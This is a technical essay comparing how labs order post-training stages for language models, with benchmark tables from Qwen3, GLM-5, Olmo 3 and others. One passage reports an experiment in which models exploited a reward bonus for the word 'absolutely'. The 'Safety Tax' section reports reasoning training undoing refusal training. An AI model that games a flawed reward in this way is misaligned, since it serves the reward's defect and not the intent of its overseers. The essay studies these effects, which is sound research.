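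### What the scores can show about the last stage

Zyphra publishes no stage-by-stage comparison. It compares the SFT checkpoint with the finished model:

| Benchmark | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 68.3 | 89.1 |
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 71.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 54.8 | 64.8 |
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 66.6 | 85.6 |
| IFBench (harder instructions) | 30.2 | 52.6 |
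| Creative Writing v3 | 46.7 | 63.0 |

LiveCodeBench is the only benchmark with scores from both just before and after behavioural RL, the last stage, though they appear in separate tables. The score went from 65.0 to 64.8, so the stage seems to have barely reduced the model's coding ability. Its effect on mathematics is unclear because the earlier scores come from 2025 contests and the later ones from 2026 contests. Zyphra's headline result of 91.9% on AIME 2025, which combines many attempts at each problem, also comes from the checkpoint before behavioural RL. Washbourne and colleagues justify using that checkpoint by saying that the last stage does not target mathematics. That is true, but the stage could still affect mathematical ability.

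The finished model is still weak at chat for its size. On EQBench, a test of emotional understanding, it scored 73.0, while three similarly sized models from Alibaba and Google scored between 79.5 and 80.2. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of training order, because the SFT data, 75% of which was reasoning traces, could also explain it.

### One score for 17,900 tokens

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. The model writes 17,600 tokens of reasoning, the median length in ZAYA's warm-up, and then a 300-token answer. Real traces for chat prompts may well be shorter, since the warm-up used mathematics and puzzles. The reward model gives the answer a single score, which GRPO turns into an advantage $A$. Leaving out the limits on how far one batch can move the model, the update follows

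$$A \sum_{t=1}^{17{,}900} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term in the sum is the change in weights that would make one token more probable. All 17,900 terms get the same $A$, and 98.3% of them belong to the reasoning trace. If the trace gives a wrong definition at token 4,000 and corrects it at token 9,000, a high score makes both the mistake and the correction more probable, because the score does not distinguish between them.

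Averaging over many rollouts recovers some of this information. GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that listing the user's requirements before drafting raises the rescaled score by 0.1 on average, and that half of all rollouts do it. With 16 rollouts for one prompt, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.1. Over 128 prompts, or 2,048 rollouts, the standard error falls to about 0.044 and the effect becomes detectable. Training on preference scores can therefore teach a model habits that help across many prompts, but it is a poor way to teach which step of a particular argument was wrong, because that step may never occur again.

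A checker's reward has the same problem because it is also one number for the whole rollout, but it depends more closely on the reasoning. A model that leaves out 19 when adding the primes below 20 gets the wrong total and no reward. An explanation of opportunity cost can read equally well after a careful or a rambling trace, so a larger share of the preference score's effect on the trace is noise.

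This is a reason to run reasoning RL first. Reasoning RL can use checkers to train the long chains of steps, so the preference stage has to change little more than the final answer. The drawback is that noise from a late preference stage also affects reasoning the model has already learned, and no later stage repairs the damage. Zyphra's low learning rate and short final stage both limit that damage.

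### Multi-turn prompts, single-turn judgements

For its 80,000 chat prompts, Zyphra cites two public NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The newer one only partly fits the usual description of preference data as comparisons of two short replies to one prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons. The prompts average 3.5 turns of context, up from 2.8 in HelpSteer2, so many are conversations. But the annotators compared two versions of the last reply only. Language models wrote the earlier replies, and no label records whether any of those replies sent the conversation in the wrong direction.

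The replies are short too, averaging 1,695 characters, or roughly 420 tokens of English. Even those in the coding part average only 2,101 characters. "Single-turn" therefore fairly describes what annotators judged, although they read more than one turn.

Some preference datasets use multi-turn conversations. *InterMT* (2025) has 32,459 human judgements on conversations that mix text and images, covering both individual turns and whole conversations. About 42% of its 52,600 conversations have five or more turns. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta describe preference data for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some annotators chat with a character live and compare two possible replies after every turn. The next turn then follows from a real exchange, although each judgement still concerns one reply.

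Judging a conversation turn by turn would reduce the credit problem, because each score would cover fewer tokens, but it would not remove it, since the reasoning before a single reply can run to thousands of tokens. In agent tasks, a model calls tools many times before it reports back, so a final judgement covers even more tokens. ZAYA's recipe has no RL stage for such tasks. On $\tau^2$, a benchmark of conversations that require tools, ZAYA scored 36.3, while two small Qwen models scored 52.9 and 82.1. Washbourne and colleagues attribute the weakness to their choice of data and training, but comparing these scores does not separate the effects of those choices from the effect of stage order.

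### Preference judgements age

A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so it becomes less reliable as training changes how the policy writes. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes an extreme case. A preference model trained on responses from ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Llama and other models was tested on pairs of responses from the model it was meant to improve. It agreed with human assessors on 56% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

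Meta had dealt with the problem by collecting judgements repeatedly. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, Meta used newer versions to write the responses and added more multi-turn samples. Annotators found it harder to choose between the responses and rated a much larger share of pairs as nearly equal. When the gap between two scores shrinks from 1 to 0.2, the predicted chance that a labeller picks the better response falls from 73% to 55%. Each new label therefore carries less information, at a time when the old labels are no longer reliable.

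Meta took the same approach with its character chats. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of their model between January 2024 and September 2025. In each cycle they gathered new conversations and trained new reward models on the combined data. They also rebuilt one of their SFT datasets for every version, using preference models to select responses to the most recent user traffic, so that the examples stayed close to what the current model would write. Meta evidently thought fresh data was worth the expense, but this alone does not show how quickly an old reward model loses accuracy.

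Reasoning RL changes the policy a great deal, but this is a reason to put preference training last only if the lab collects new comparisons after the reasoning stage. The responses in HelpSteer3 come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, five months before DeepSeek-R1 and 21 months before ZAYA1-8B. Zyphra does not say which reward model it used or what data that model was trained on. If the comparisons were as old as HelpSteer3's, reasoning RL would probably have made ZAYA1-8B's responses less like the ones compared, and an early preference stage would have suited the reward model better.

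The mismatch may also be smaller than the overall change in the model, because reasoning RL mostly changes the reasoning trace. A reward model that scores only the final answer, as DeepSeek's helpfulness model did, may be less affected. A lab that trains on preferences first can use its comparisons before reasoning training changes the model, but its main worry is then that the later training will make the model forget what it learned from them.

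### Reasoning during preference training

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, at Princeton and the University of Alberta, tested whether a preference score can train reasoning. They started from the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used SFT on about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash to teach each model to write a reasoning trace before its response. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 chat prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and a reward model that scored the response but not the trace. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model in the same way on examples without the traces.

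The table gives the average over three chat benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100.

| Starting model | After SFT, no trace | After SFT, with trace | After preference RL, no trace | After preference RL, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

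All four models chat better when they reason first. During RL with a preference score, the advantage of reasoning grew for the instruct models, from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen. For the base models, the advantage was already present after SFT and then shrank slightly. Language models graded these benchmarks, but in a small blind test on 50 prompts, people also preferred the reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B to the version without reasoning 62% of the time.

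The traces changed as the averaging argument predicts, toward general habits that are useful on many prompts. After RL, the best Llama model more often listed the user's constraints before planning and revised earlier parts of its plan. The experiment was also an easier case than ZAYA's would be, because the trace and response together could total at most 4,096 tokens, less than a quarter of ZAYA's median length in the warm-up.

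These results did not require reasoning RL beforehand. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the preference reward directly to the two base models, without the SFT. Reasoning raised the chat average from 9.8 to 15.6 for Llama and from 23.5 to 29.0 for Qwen. The experiment therefore supports reasoning during preference training, but it doesn't show whether a separate reasoning stage should come first.

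In a smaller test closer to ZAYA's order, Bhaskar and colleagues applied their preference training to OpenThinker2-7B, a Qwen-based model already trained to reason about mathematics. Its average over the three chat benchmarks and a creative-writing test rose from 37.4 to 40.5. The Qwen base model that had only the short SFT started lower, at 31.5, but finished higher, at 42.4. This is mild evidence against a long mathematical stage before preference training, at least for chat. However, the two models had learned from different examples, and nobody ran the stages on OpenThinker2 in the opposite order.

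Bhaskar and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of reward, using Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and 120 RL steps in every case. These are the scores for the version that reasons:

| RL prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

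Training on mathematics alone did not improve chat scores, consistent with DeepSeek's flat chat scores during reasoning RL. The mixture kept most of the gain in mathematics and on WildBench but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. It had only about 60 steps' worth of chat prompts, so some of that loss may come from less chat training rather than conflict between the rewards. Comparing a run of 60 steps of mathematics then 60 of chat with a run in the reverse order would have tested the effect of order directly.

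Reasoning also made it easier for the model to exploit a bad reward. In a separate run, Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward model's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of the reasoning model's responses, compared with 19% for the model that answered directly. By step 100, both were at about 95%. If this holds for other flaws in reward models, a model that goes through reasoning RL before preference training will exploit them sooner.

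## Qwen3 and GLM-5: what a final preference stage costs reasoning

DeepSeek and Zyphra published few scores from just before and just after preference training, so how much running it late hurt their models' reasoning is mostly guesswork. *Qwen3 Technical Report*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides better evidence. It gives scores for Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, after each of the last three of its four training stages. The model's scores in competition mathematics and programming were highest after the second stage, reasoning RL, and fell by two to three points over the next two stages.

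### The four stages of Qwen3

Qwen3's training begins with SFT on long reasoning traces. The team used an older Qwen model to remove problems that were hard to check or that the model could already solve without reasoning. A second model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions, and the team discarded those with wrong answers, obvious guesswork, heavy repetition or mixed languages. They kept this stage short to teach the pattern of reasoning while leaving room for reinforcement learning to improve on it.

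For reasoning RL, the team used GRPO on only 3,995 problems, each with a checker. The problems were new to the model and as hard as possible while still learnable. On the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, 170 training steps raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1.

The third stage, thinking mode fusion, teaches the model to answer without a reasoning trace when the user wants a quick reply, so developers need only one model for quick and reasoned answers. The stage is SFT on a mix of examples with traces and examples with empty ones, and a flag in the prompt selects the mode. Because the team knew that this could damage reasoning, it had the stage-two model write the examples with traces by solving the problems from stage one again.

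General RL, the last stage, trains the model to match human preferences and also to follow instructions, keep to formats, call tools and answer from retrieved documents. Rules provide the reward where possible. Otherwise, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response against a reference answer if there is one. For open-ended requests with no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences provides the reward.

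### What rose and what fell

The table shows Qwen3-32B's scores in thinking mode. CounterFactQA tests whether the model detects false premises in questions, and ToolUse tests tool calls. Both are the team's own benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains very hard science questions.

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL | Change in fusion | Change in general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
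| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | +5.4 | +6.6 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | +10.9 | +6.8 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | +7.1 | +15.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Much of the decline happened during mode fusion, before preference training began. AIME fell by 2.4 points, and about four-fifths of that loss came from mode fusion. LiveCodeBench fell by 2.7 points, and slightly more than half of that loss came from general RL.

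The AIME figures are also noisy. The team sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 problems, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 1.2 points. The 0.5-point fall during general RL could easily be chance, and even the full 2.4 points amount to less than one problem in 30.

The Qwen team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to handle complex problems, and says it accepted this loss for greater overall versatility. The explanation is plausible, since the team doesn't list competition mathematics or programming among the abilities targeted by general RL. DeepSeek kept reasoning problems in R1's final RL stage, and R1's AIME and LiveCodeBench scores rose slightly during that stage.

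When the model answered without a reasoning trace, general RL raised its AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and left its LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged. The model had not become worse at mathematics in general, so the damage, if it was real, probably affected how it used long traces.

Alibaba later moved away from fusing the thinking and non-thinking modes. *Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507*, a checkpoint described in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), has no switch between them, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes separate SFT data for thinking and non-thinking models. This fits the view that fusion hurt mathematics more than the other late stage did, though separate models have other advantages.

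### How a later stage causes forgetting

Forgetting happens because each update to the shared weights depends only on the examples in the current batch. If the batch contains only chat prompts, getting worse at algebra does not increase the loss.

Suppose $L_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on the earlier task, $g_{\text{old}}$ is its gradient, and $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the new task's loss. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, which changes the old loss by approximately

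$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^\top H\, g_{\text{new}}$$

where $H$ describes how the old loss curves. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative and the new training helps the old task. When they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$, $g_{\text{new}} = (-0.5, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. Ignoring the curvature term, one step lowers the new loss by 0.125 and raises the old loss by 0.05. Replay, which means mixing earlier examples into the batch, adds $g_{\text{old}}$ to the update. This protects the earlier ability, since the old loss now falls by 0.05, but it slows the new training, since the new loss falls by only 0.075.

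The curvature term matters most when the earlier stage has trained the model to the minimum of its loss. At that point $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero, and any step in a direction where the old loss curves upwards increases that loss.

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, turn a version of this observation into two theorems about SFT and RL. They assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution and that rewards are bounded. For SFT followed by RL, they also assume that the SFT model matches its training data exactly and that RL then finds the best possible solution to the KL-penalised objective. The SFT loss then rises by

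$$C_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_y\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\, r(x,y)\right] \ge 0$$

with $y$ drawn from the SFT model. If that model gives two responses with equal probability and they earn rewards of 1 and 0, the loss rises by 0.12 at $\beta = 1$ and by 4.3 at $\beta = 0.1$. A weaker KL penalty lets RL move the model further from its SFT examples.

The theorem guarantees only that the loss does not fall. This is unsurprising, because it assumes a model that already matches its data perfectly and so cannot match it any better. A higher SFT loss also does not necessarily mean worse answers, since a model that learns to prefer the better of two example responses improves while moving away from the data.

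The second theorem covers RL followed by SFT, the order of Qwen3's second and third stages. Niu and colleagues assume that the RL model is at a peak of the reward, that every move away from it lowers the reward by at least some minimum amount, and that SFT moves the model. Under these assumptions, SFT must lower the reward. Real training runs rarely reach such a peak, so the theorem does not predict how much Qwen3 should have lost.

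In a small experiment, they trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable, using a dataset of 10,657 sentences. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose above that of the original model. When SFT followed RL, accuracy ended at about 67%, below the original model's 69%. Since the SFT examples contained correct labels, that drop probably reflects the training settings as well as any conflict between the two methods. Neither the theorems nor the experiment covers one RL stage followed by another, which is what Qwen3 would have had without fusion.

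Evidence from larger models is less alarming. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly afterwards, then corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with moderate meaning 10% to 20% of questions. The study measured the loss of knowledge from pretraining, so its results are only indirect evidence of how a preference stage affects the gains from reasoning RL.

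Their method shows a weakness in Qwen's table. A two-point fall in an average could mean that the model stopped solving two problems in a hundred, or that it stopped solving twelve and started solving ten others. The second case would involve much more forgetting.

### Replay, penalties and GLM-5's distillation

Qwen3's fusion stage includes the stage-two model's own solutions in its SFT data, which is a form of replay. The model's AIME score still fell by 1.9 points. The loss might have been larger without those solutions, but the Qwen team did not publish a run that leaves them out.

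Developers normally calculate a KL penalty on the current stage's prompts. During a chat stage, the penalty therefore limits how much chat responses change and protects mathematical ability only indirectly, through the shared weights. It also slows learning, so Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University removed it from reasoning RL when training *GLM-5*.

Developers can also merge the models from before and after a training stage by averaging their weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found merging to be the best remedy for abilities lost to RLHF. But Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

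GLM-5's developers chose distillation. After SFT, they ran reasoning RL on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, in roughly equal shares. They then ran agentic RL on more than 10,000 software engineering tasks, as well as terminal and search tasks. The third stage, general RL, rewarded correct answers, empathy and natural style, and quality on particular tasks such as translation and role-play. The developers scored responses with a combination of rules and two kinds of learned judge. They also used responses by human experts as examples of style, because optimising on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic answers.

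GLM-5's developers expected this sequence to wear away earlier abilities, so they added on-policy distillation at the end. The final checkpoints of earlier stages serve as teachers. The current model receives prompts from a teacher's own training set, writes a response, and gets this advantage for each token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

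If the current model gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the advantage is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. The average advantage is the negative of the KL divergence between the two models, so it is zero only when they agree and negative otherwise.

This approach avoids two of the problems with a preference score. Each token gets its own signal, so a long trace is no longer scored with a single number. Each response is also compared with the teacher instead of a group of other rollouts, so GLM-5's developers sampled one response per prompt instead of the 32 they had used in reasoning RL.

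Like replay, distillation reuses old prompts, and like a KL penalty, it pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the teacher in this setup "a memory of a previous training stage".

How much reasoning ability GLM-5 recovered is unknown. According to its description, the distillation stage swiftly restores earlier skills, but the description includes no before-and-after scores and no ablation (a comparison run without the stage). GLM-5's strong benchmark results are consistent with that claim, but also with the model having forgotten little in the first place.

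The best related evidence comes from the Qwen3 Technical Report, which compares RL with on-policy distillation from a larger model, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. RL raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours. Distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours. On-policy distillation can therefore transfer reasoning quickly, but this student was learning from a stronger teacher, not recovering an ability it had lost.

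### Safety training after reasoning training

The losses in Qwen3 were small, perhaps because its developers took care to limit them. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how large the loss can be without such care. They used SFT to train s1.1-32B, a model that had already learned to reason, to refuse harmful requests. They made five passes through 1,000 examples, with no mathematics mixed in.

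They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every response has a short, fixed reasoning trace followed by a refusal. The examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset, have long traces. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and had another model judge the answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers judged harmful.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
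|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the reasoning average fell by 30.9 points, to below the original chat model's. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7.1 points but left the harmful score at 30.8, almost twice the original model's. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning the safety tax. Their finding contradicts an earlier claim by SafeChain's creators that training on SafeChain data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks.

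The tax also appeared in two other reasoning models, but its size varied. DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 15.2 points and that of LIMO-32B by 14.6. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1.0 point, possibly because the SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model. However, it reduced that model's harmful score only from 50.7 to 42.1. After SafeChain, LIMO's GPQA score fell by 8.1 points and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5.

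Some of this loss may come from the format of the examples. A thousand short traces, repeated five times, could teach a model to cut its reasoning short on every prompt, including mathematics. Huang and colleagues would have needed a control with equally short traces on harmless questions to separate that effect from the effect of refusal itself. Their experiment also used SFT, whereas Qwen3 and GLM-5 used RL with several kinds of reward. It shows that a small, narrow final stage can severely damage reasoning, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much a typical preference stage reduces it.

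Later research mostly accepts that the tax exists and tries to reduce it. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, which should differ less from what it would normally write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model's starting point and uses RL with checkable rewards to avoid it.

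No 2026 paper seems to directly replicate or rebut the 2025 experiment. The closest to an objection is *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other. Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but three models and two datasets are not enough to establish that.

### Which loss a lab would rather accept

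The *Safety Tax* table also contains evidence about the opposite order, in which safety training comes before reasoning training. Qwen-32B-Instruct had already learned to refuse many harmful requests, but reasoning training raised its harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4. Reasoning training can therefore undo much of a model's earlier safety training. The reasoning training here was SFT on traces, and reasoning RL might do less harm.

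No later stage can overwrite what the last one teaches, so if a lab expects each stage to damage the one before, its choice of last stage shows which behaviour it least wants to lose. In its final stage, Qwen3-32B lost 2.4 points on AIME but gained 12 on IFEval and 22 on ToolUse. For a general assistant this is an easy choice, because far more users need a model to follow instructions than to solve a few more competition problems. A team building a model to prove theorems might well choose differently.

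The order of training stages is only weak evidence of a lab's priorities unless the lab explains it, as the Qwen team did. Tülu 3's order came at least partly from adding a new stage to an existing recipe. A final stage may also be too brief to change the model much. Distillation makes the order even weaker evidence. GLM-5's final stage distills from both its reasoning checkpoint and its general one, so if it works as intended, its developers did not have to choose between them.

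## Llama 4 and Olmo 3: whether early preference training limits exploration

An earlier training stage can limit a later one, because reinforcement learning (RL) can only reward responses that the model produces. Two labs have published opposite views of how preference training affects exploration, the search through varied responses. Meta wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its announcement of the Llama 4 models, that SFT and DPO can restrict exploration in a later RL stage, so it put DPO at the end. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) runs DPO before reasoning RL in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and it tested that choice for Olmo 3.

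### Meta's recipe and Ai2's

Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with light SFT, then online RL, in which the model writes fresh responses throughout training, and then light DPO. Meta says SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model" and so lower its accuracy after RL, particularly in reasoning, code and mathematics. To keep SFT light, Meta removed more than half of the data, which Llama models had judged too easy. For Llama 4 Behemoth, a teacher model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95%. During RL, Meta repeatedly used the current model to select prompts of medium or high difficulty. The final DPO stage dealt with what Meta calls corner cases in response quality.

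The announcement contains no ablation. Llama 4 also differs from Llama 3 in architecture and pretraining data, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of training order. Meta does not say what rewards it used in the RL stage. If a reward model scored responses to some of the prompts, Maverick had preference training in the middle as well as at the end.

Ai2's order began with Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*. They built the preference pairs for DPO by comparing the SFT model's own responses with those of other models. These are the scores of their largest model, with 405 billion parameters:

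| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average, including safety | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RL then raised it by 7.4, so the model could still learn mathematics after DPO. It also kept its gains in chat. The table doesn't show whether the model would have learned more without DPO. In a separate experiment, Lambert and colleagues started RL from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints. RL reached the same reward from each, but it had to change the SFT model more, and the stronger starting point usually gave better test scores.

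### Why GRPO needs mixed results

A group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails gives GRPO no gradient. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that 16 rollouts include both a success and a failure is

$$m(p) = 1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how often this happens. Suppose model A solves each prompt 5% of the time, while model B, which has lost most of its variety, solves 10% of the prompts half the time and never solves the rest.

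| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 5% | 5% |
| Groups with mixed results | 56% | 10% |
| Rollouts needed for 64 mixed groups | about 1,830 | about 10,240 |
| Prompts it can learn from directly | all | one in ten |

The second derivative of $m$ is $-240\,[p^{14} + (1-p)^{14}]$, which is always negative. For a given average accuracy, the share of mixed groups is therefore highest when the model is equally likely to solve every prompt.

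Engineers can discard the uniform groups, as Meta and Ai2 both do, and sample more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the batches useful, but a narrow model then takes more compute to train. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the hardware that updates the weights already spent 75% of its time waiting for rollouts. Resampling also doesn't help model B learn from the prompts it never solves. Model B could improve on those only if what it learned from other prompts carried over.

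Sampling more rollouts per prompt makes each group more likely to be mixed, but it produces fewer mixed groups from the same number of rollouts. At $p = 0.05$, a group of 5 is mixed 23% of the time and a group of 64 is mixed 96% of the time, yet 1,000 rollouts yield about 45 mixed groups of 5 and only 15 mixed groups of 64. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal, 2026), a blog post about experiments on a small model, reports that runs with 5 and 64 rollouts per prompt usually ended at similar accuracy, and that using 5 took less computation early in training.

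The formula for mixed groups is closely related to pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a single prompt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so $m(p)$ is pass@16 minus the chance that all 16 attempts succeed. Model A has a pass@16 of 56% and model B has one of 10%, although their pass@1 is the same. A preference stage could raise a model's average accuracy and still make it a worse starting point for RL if it lowered pass@16. Measuring pass@k before and after preference training is therefore a fairly direct way to test Meta's explanation.

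### Variety before and after preference training

In theory, preference training should narrow a model, because the best solution to the KL-penalised objective scales each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose an SFT model is asked to sum the primes below 20, and it finds them equally often by testing each number for divisors and by crossing out multiples. Both methods give 77, but the reward model scores the first method one point higher because it reads better. The best solution then uses the first method 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.995% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

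A harder problem may later require the second method, crossing out multiples. At $\beta = 1$, 16 rollouts would almost certainly include it at least once, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the chance is about 0.07%. Real training usually stops well before it reaches this solution, so a light preference stage may do little harm even where a heavy one would remove useful methods.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF made responses significantly less diverse than SFT did, although it also helped the model handle unfamiliar prompts. But a model that writes less varied text may still solve as many problems. For example, if it always lists the primes before adding them, its answers will look alike, but it may still make different mistakes in different rollouts.

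*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO lowered the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Yet the model's pass@k on AIME, the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct, rose at every $k$ tested, up to 32.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a similar result for a recipe with two DPO stages meant to prepare a model for RL. Because the rewards in its RL tasks can take values between 0 and 1, the developers measured reward@k, the expected best reward among $k$ attempts. Reward@k was higher after DPO than before for every number of attempts and every group of held-out tasks. This supports Ai2's view that DPO can leave room for exploration. But reward@k was measured before RL, so the result does not show that the model ended up better than it would have without DPO.

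Meta's claim also concerns SFT, and newer evidence partly supports that part of it. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the paper behind the blog post, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints during training. They applied RL directly to some copies of each checkpoint and to others after SFT. On school mathematics, RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly raised both. In these experiments, RL was limited to making the model more reliable at what it could already do only when SFT came first, although many researchers had concluded that RL is always limited in this way.

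Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those instead of finding new ones. But SFT had itself raised pass@32 considerably, which left less room for RL to improve it. By 10 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL and SFT followed by RL reached about the same pass@32. On harder competition problems, direct RL did worse unless pretraining included extra mathematics.

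The variety of the SFT data also mattered. The main experiments trained the model on one solution per problem. When it was trained on all the available solutions, an average of 23 per problem, SFT alone gave a higher pass@32 than either kind of RL. Narrow examples may therefore restrict a model more than SFT itself does. None of these experiments included preference training, so they aren't direct evidence about Meta's decision to move DPO.

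### RL from the SFT and DPO checkpoints

Ai2's main test used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, its reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of the same kind of RL from the SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint. For each run, they first removed the problems that its starting checkpoint found too easy. The average covers ten benchmarks, seven of which appear here:

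| Benchmark | SFT | SFT → RL | SFT → DPO | SFT → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 88.2 | 87.9 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 42.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| BigBenchHard (varied reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
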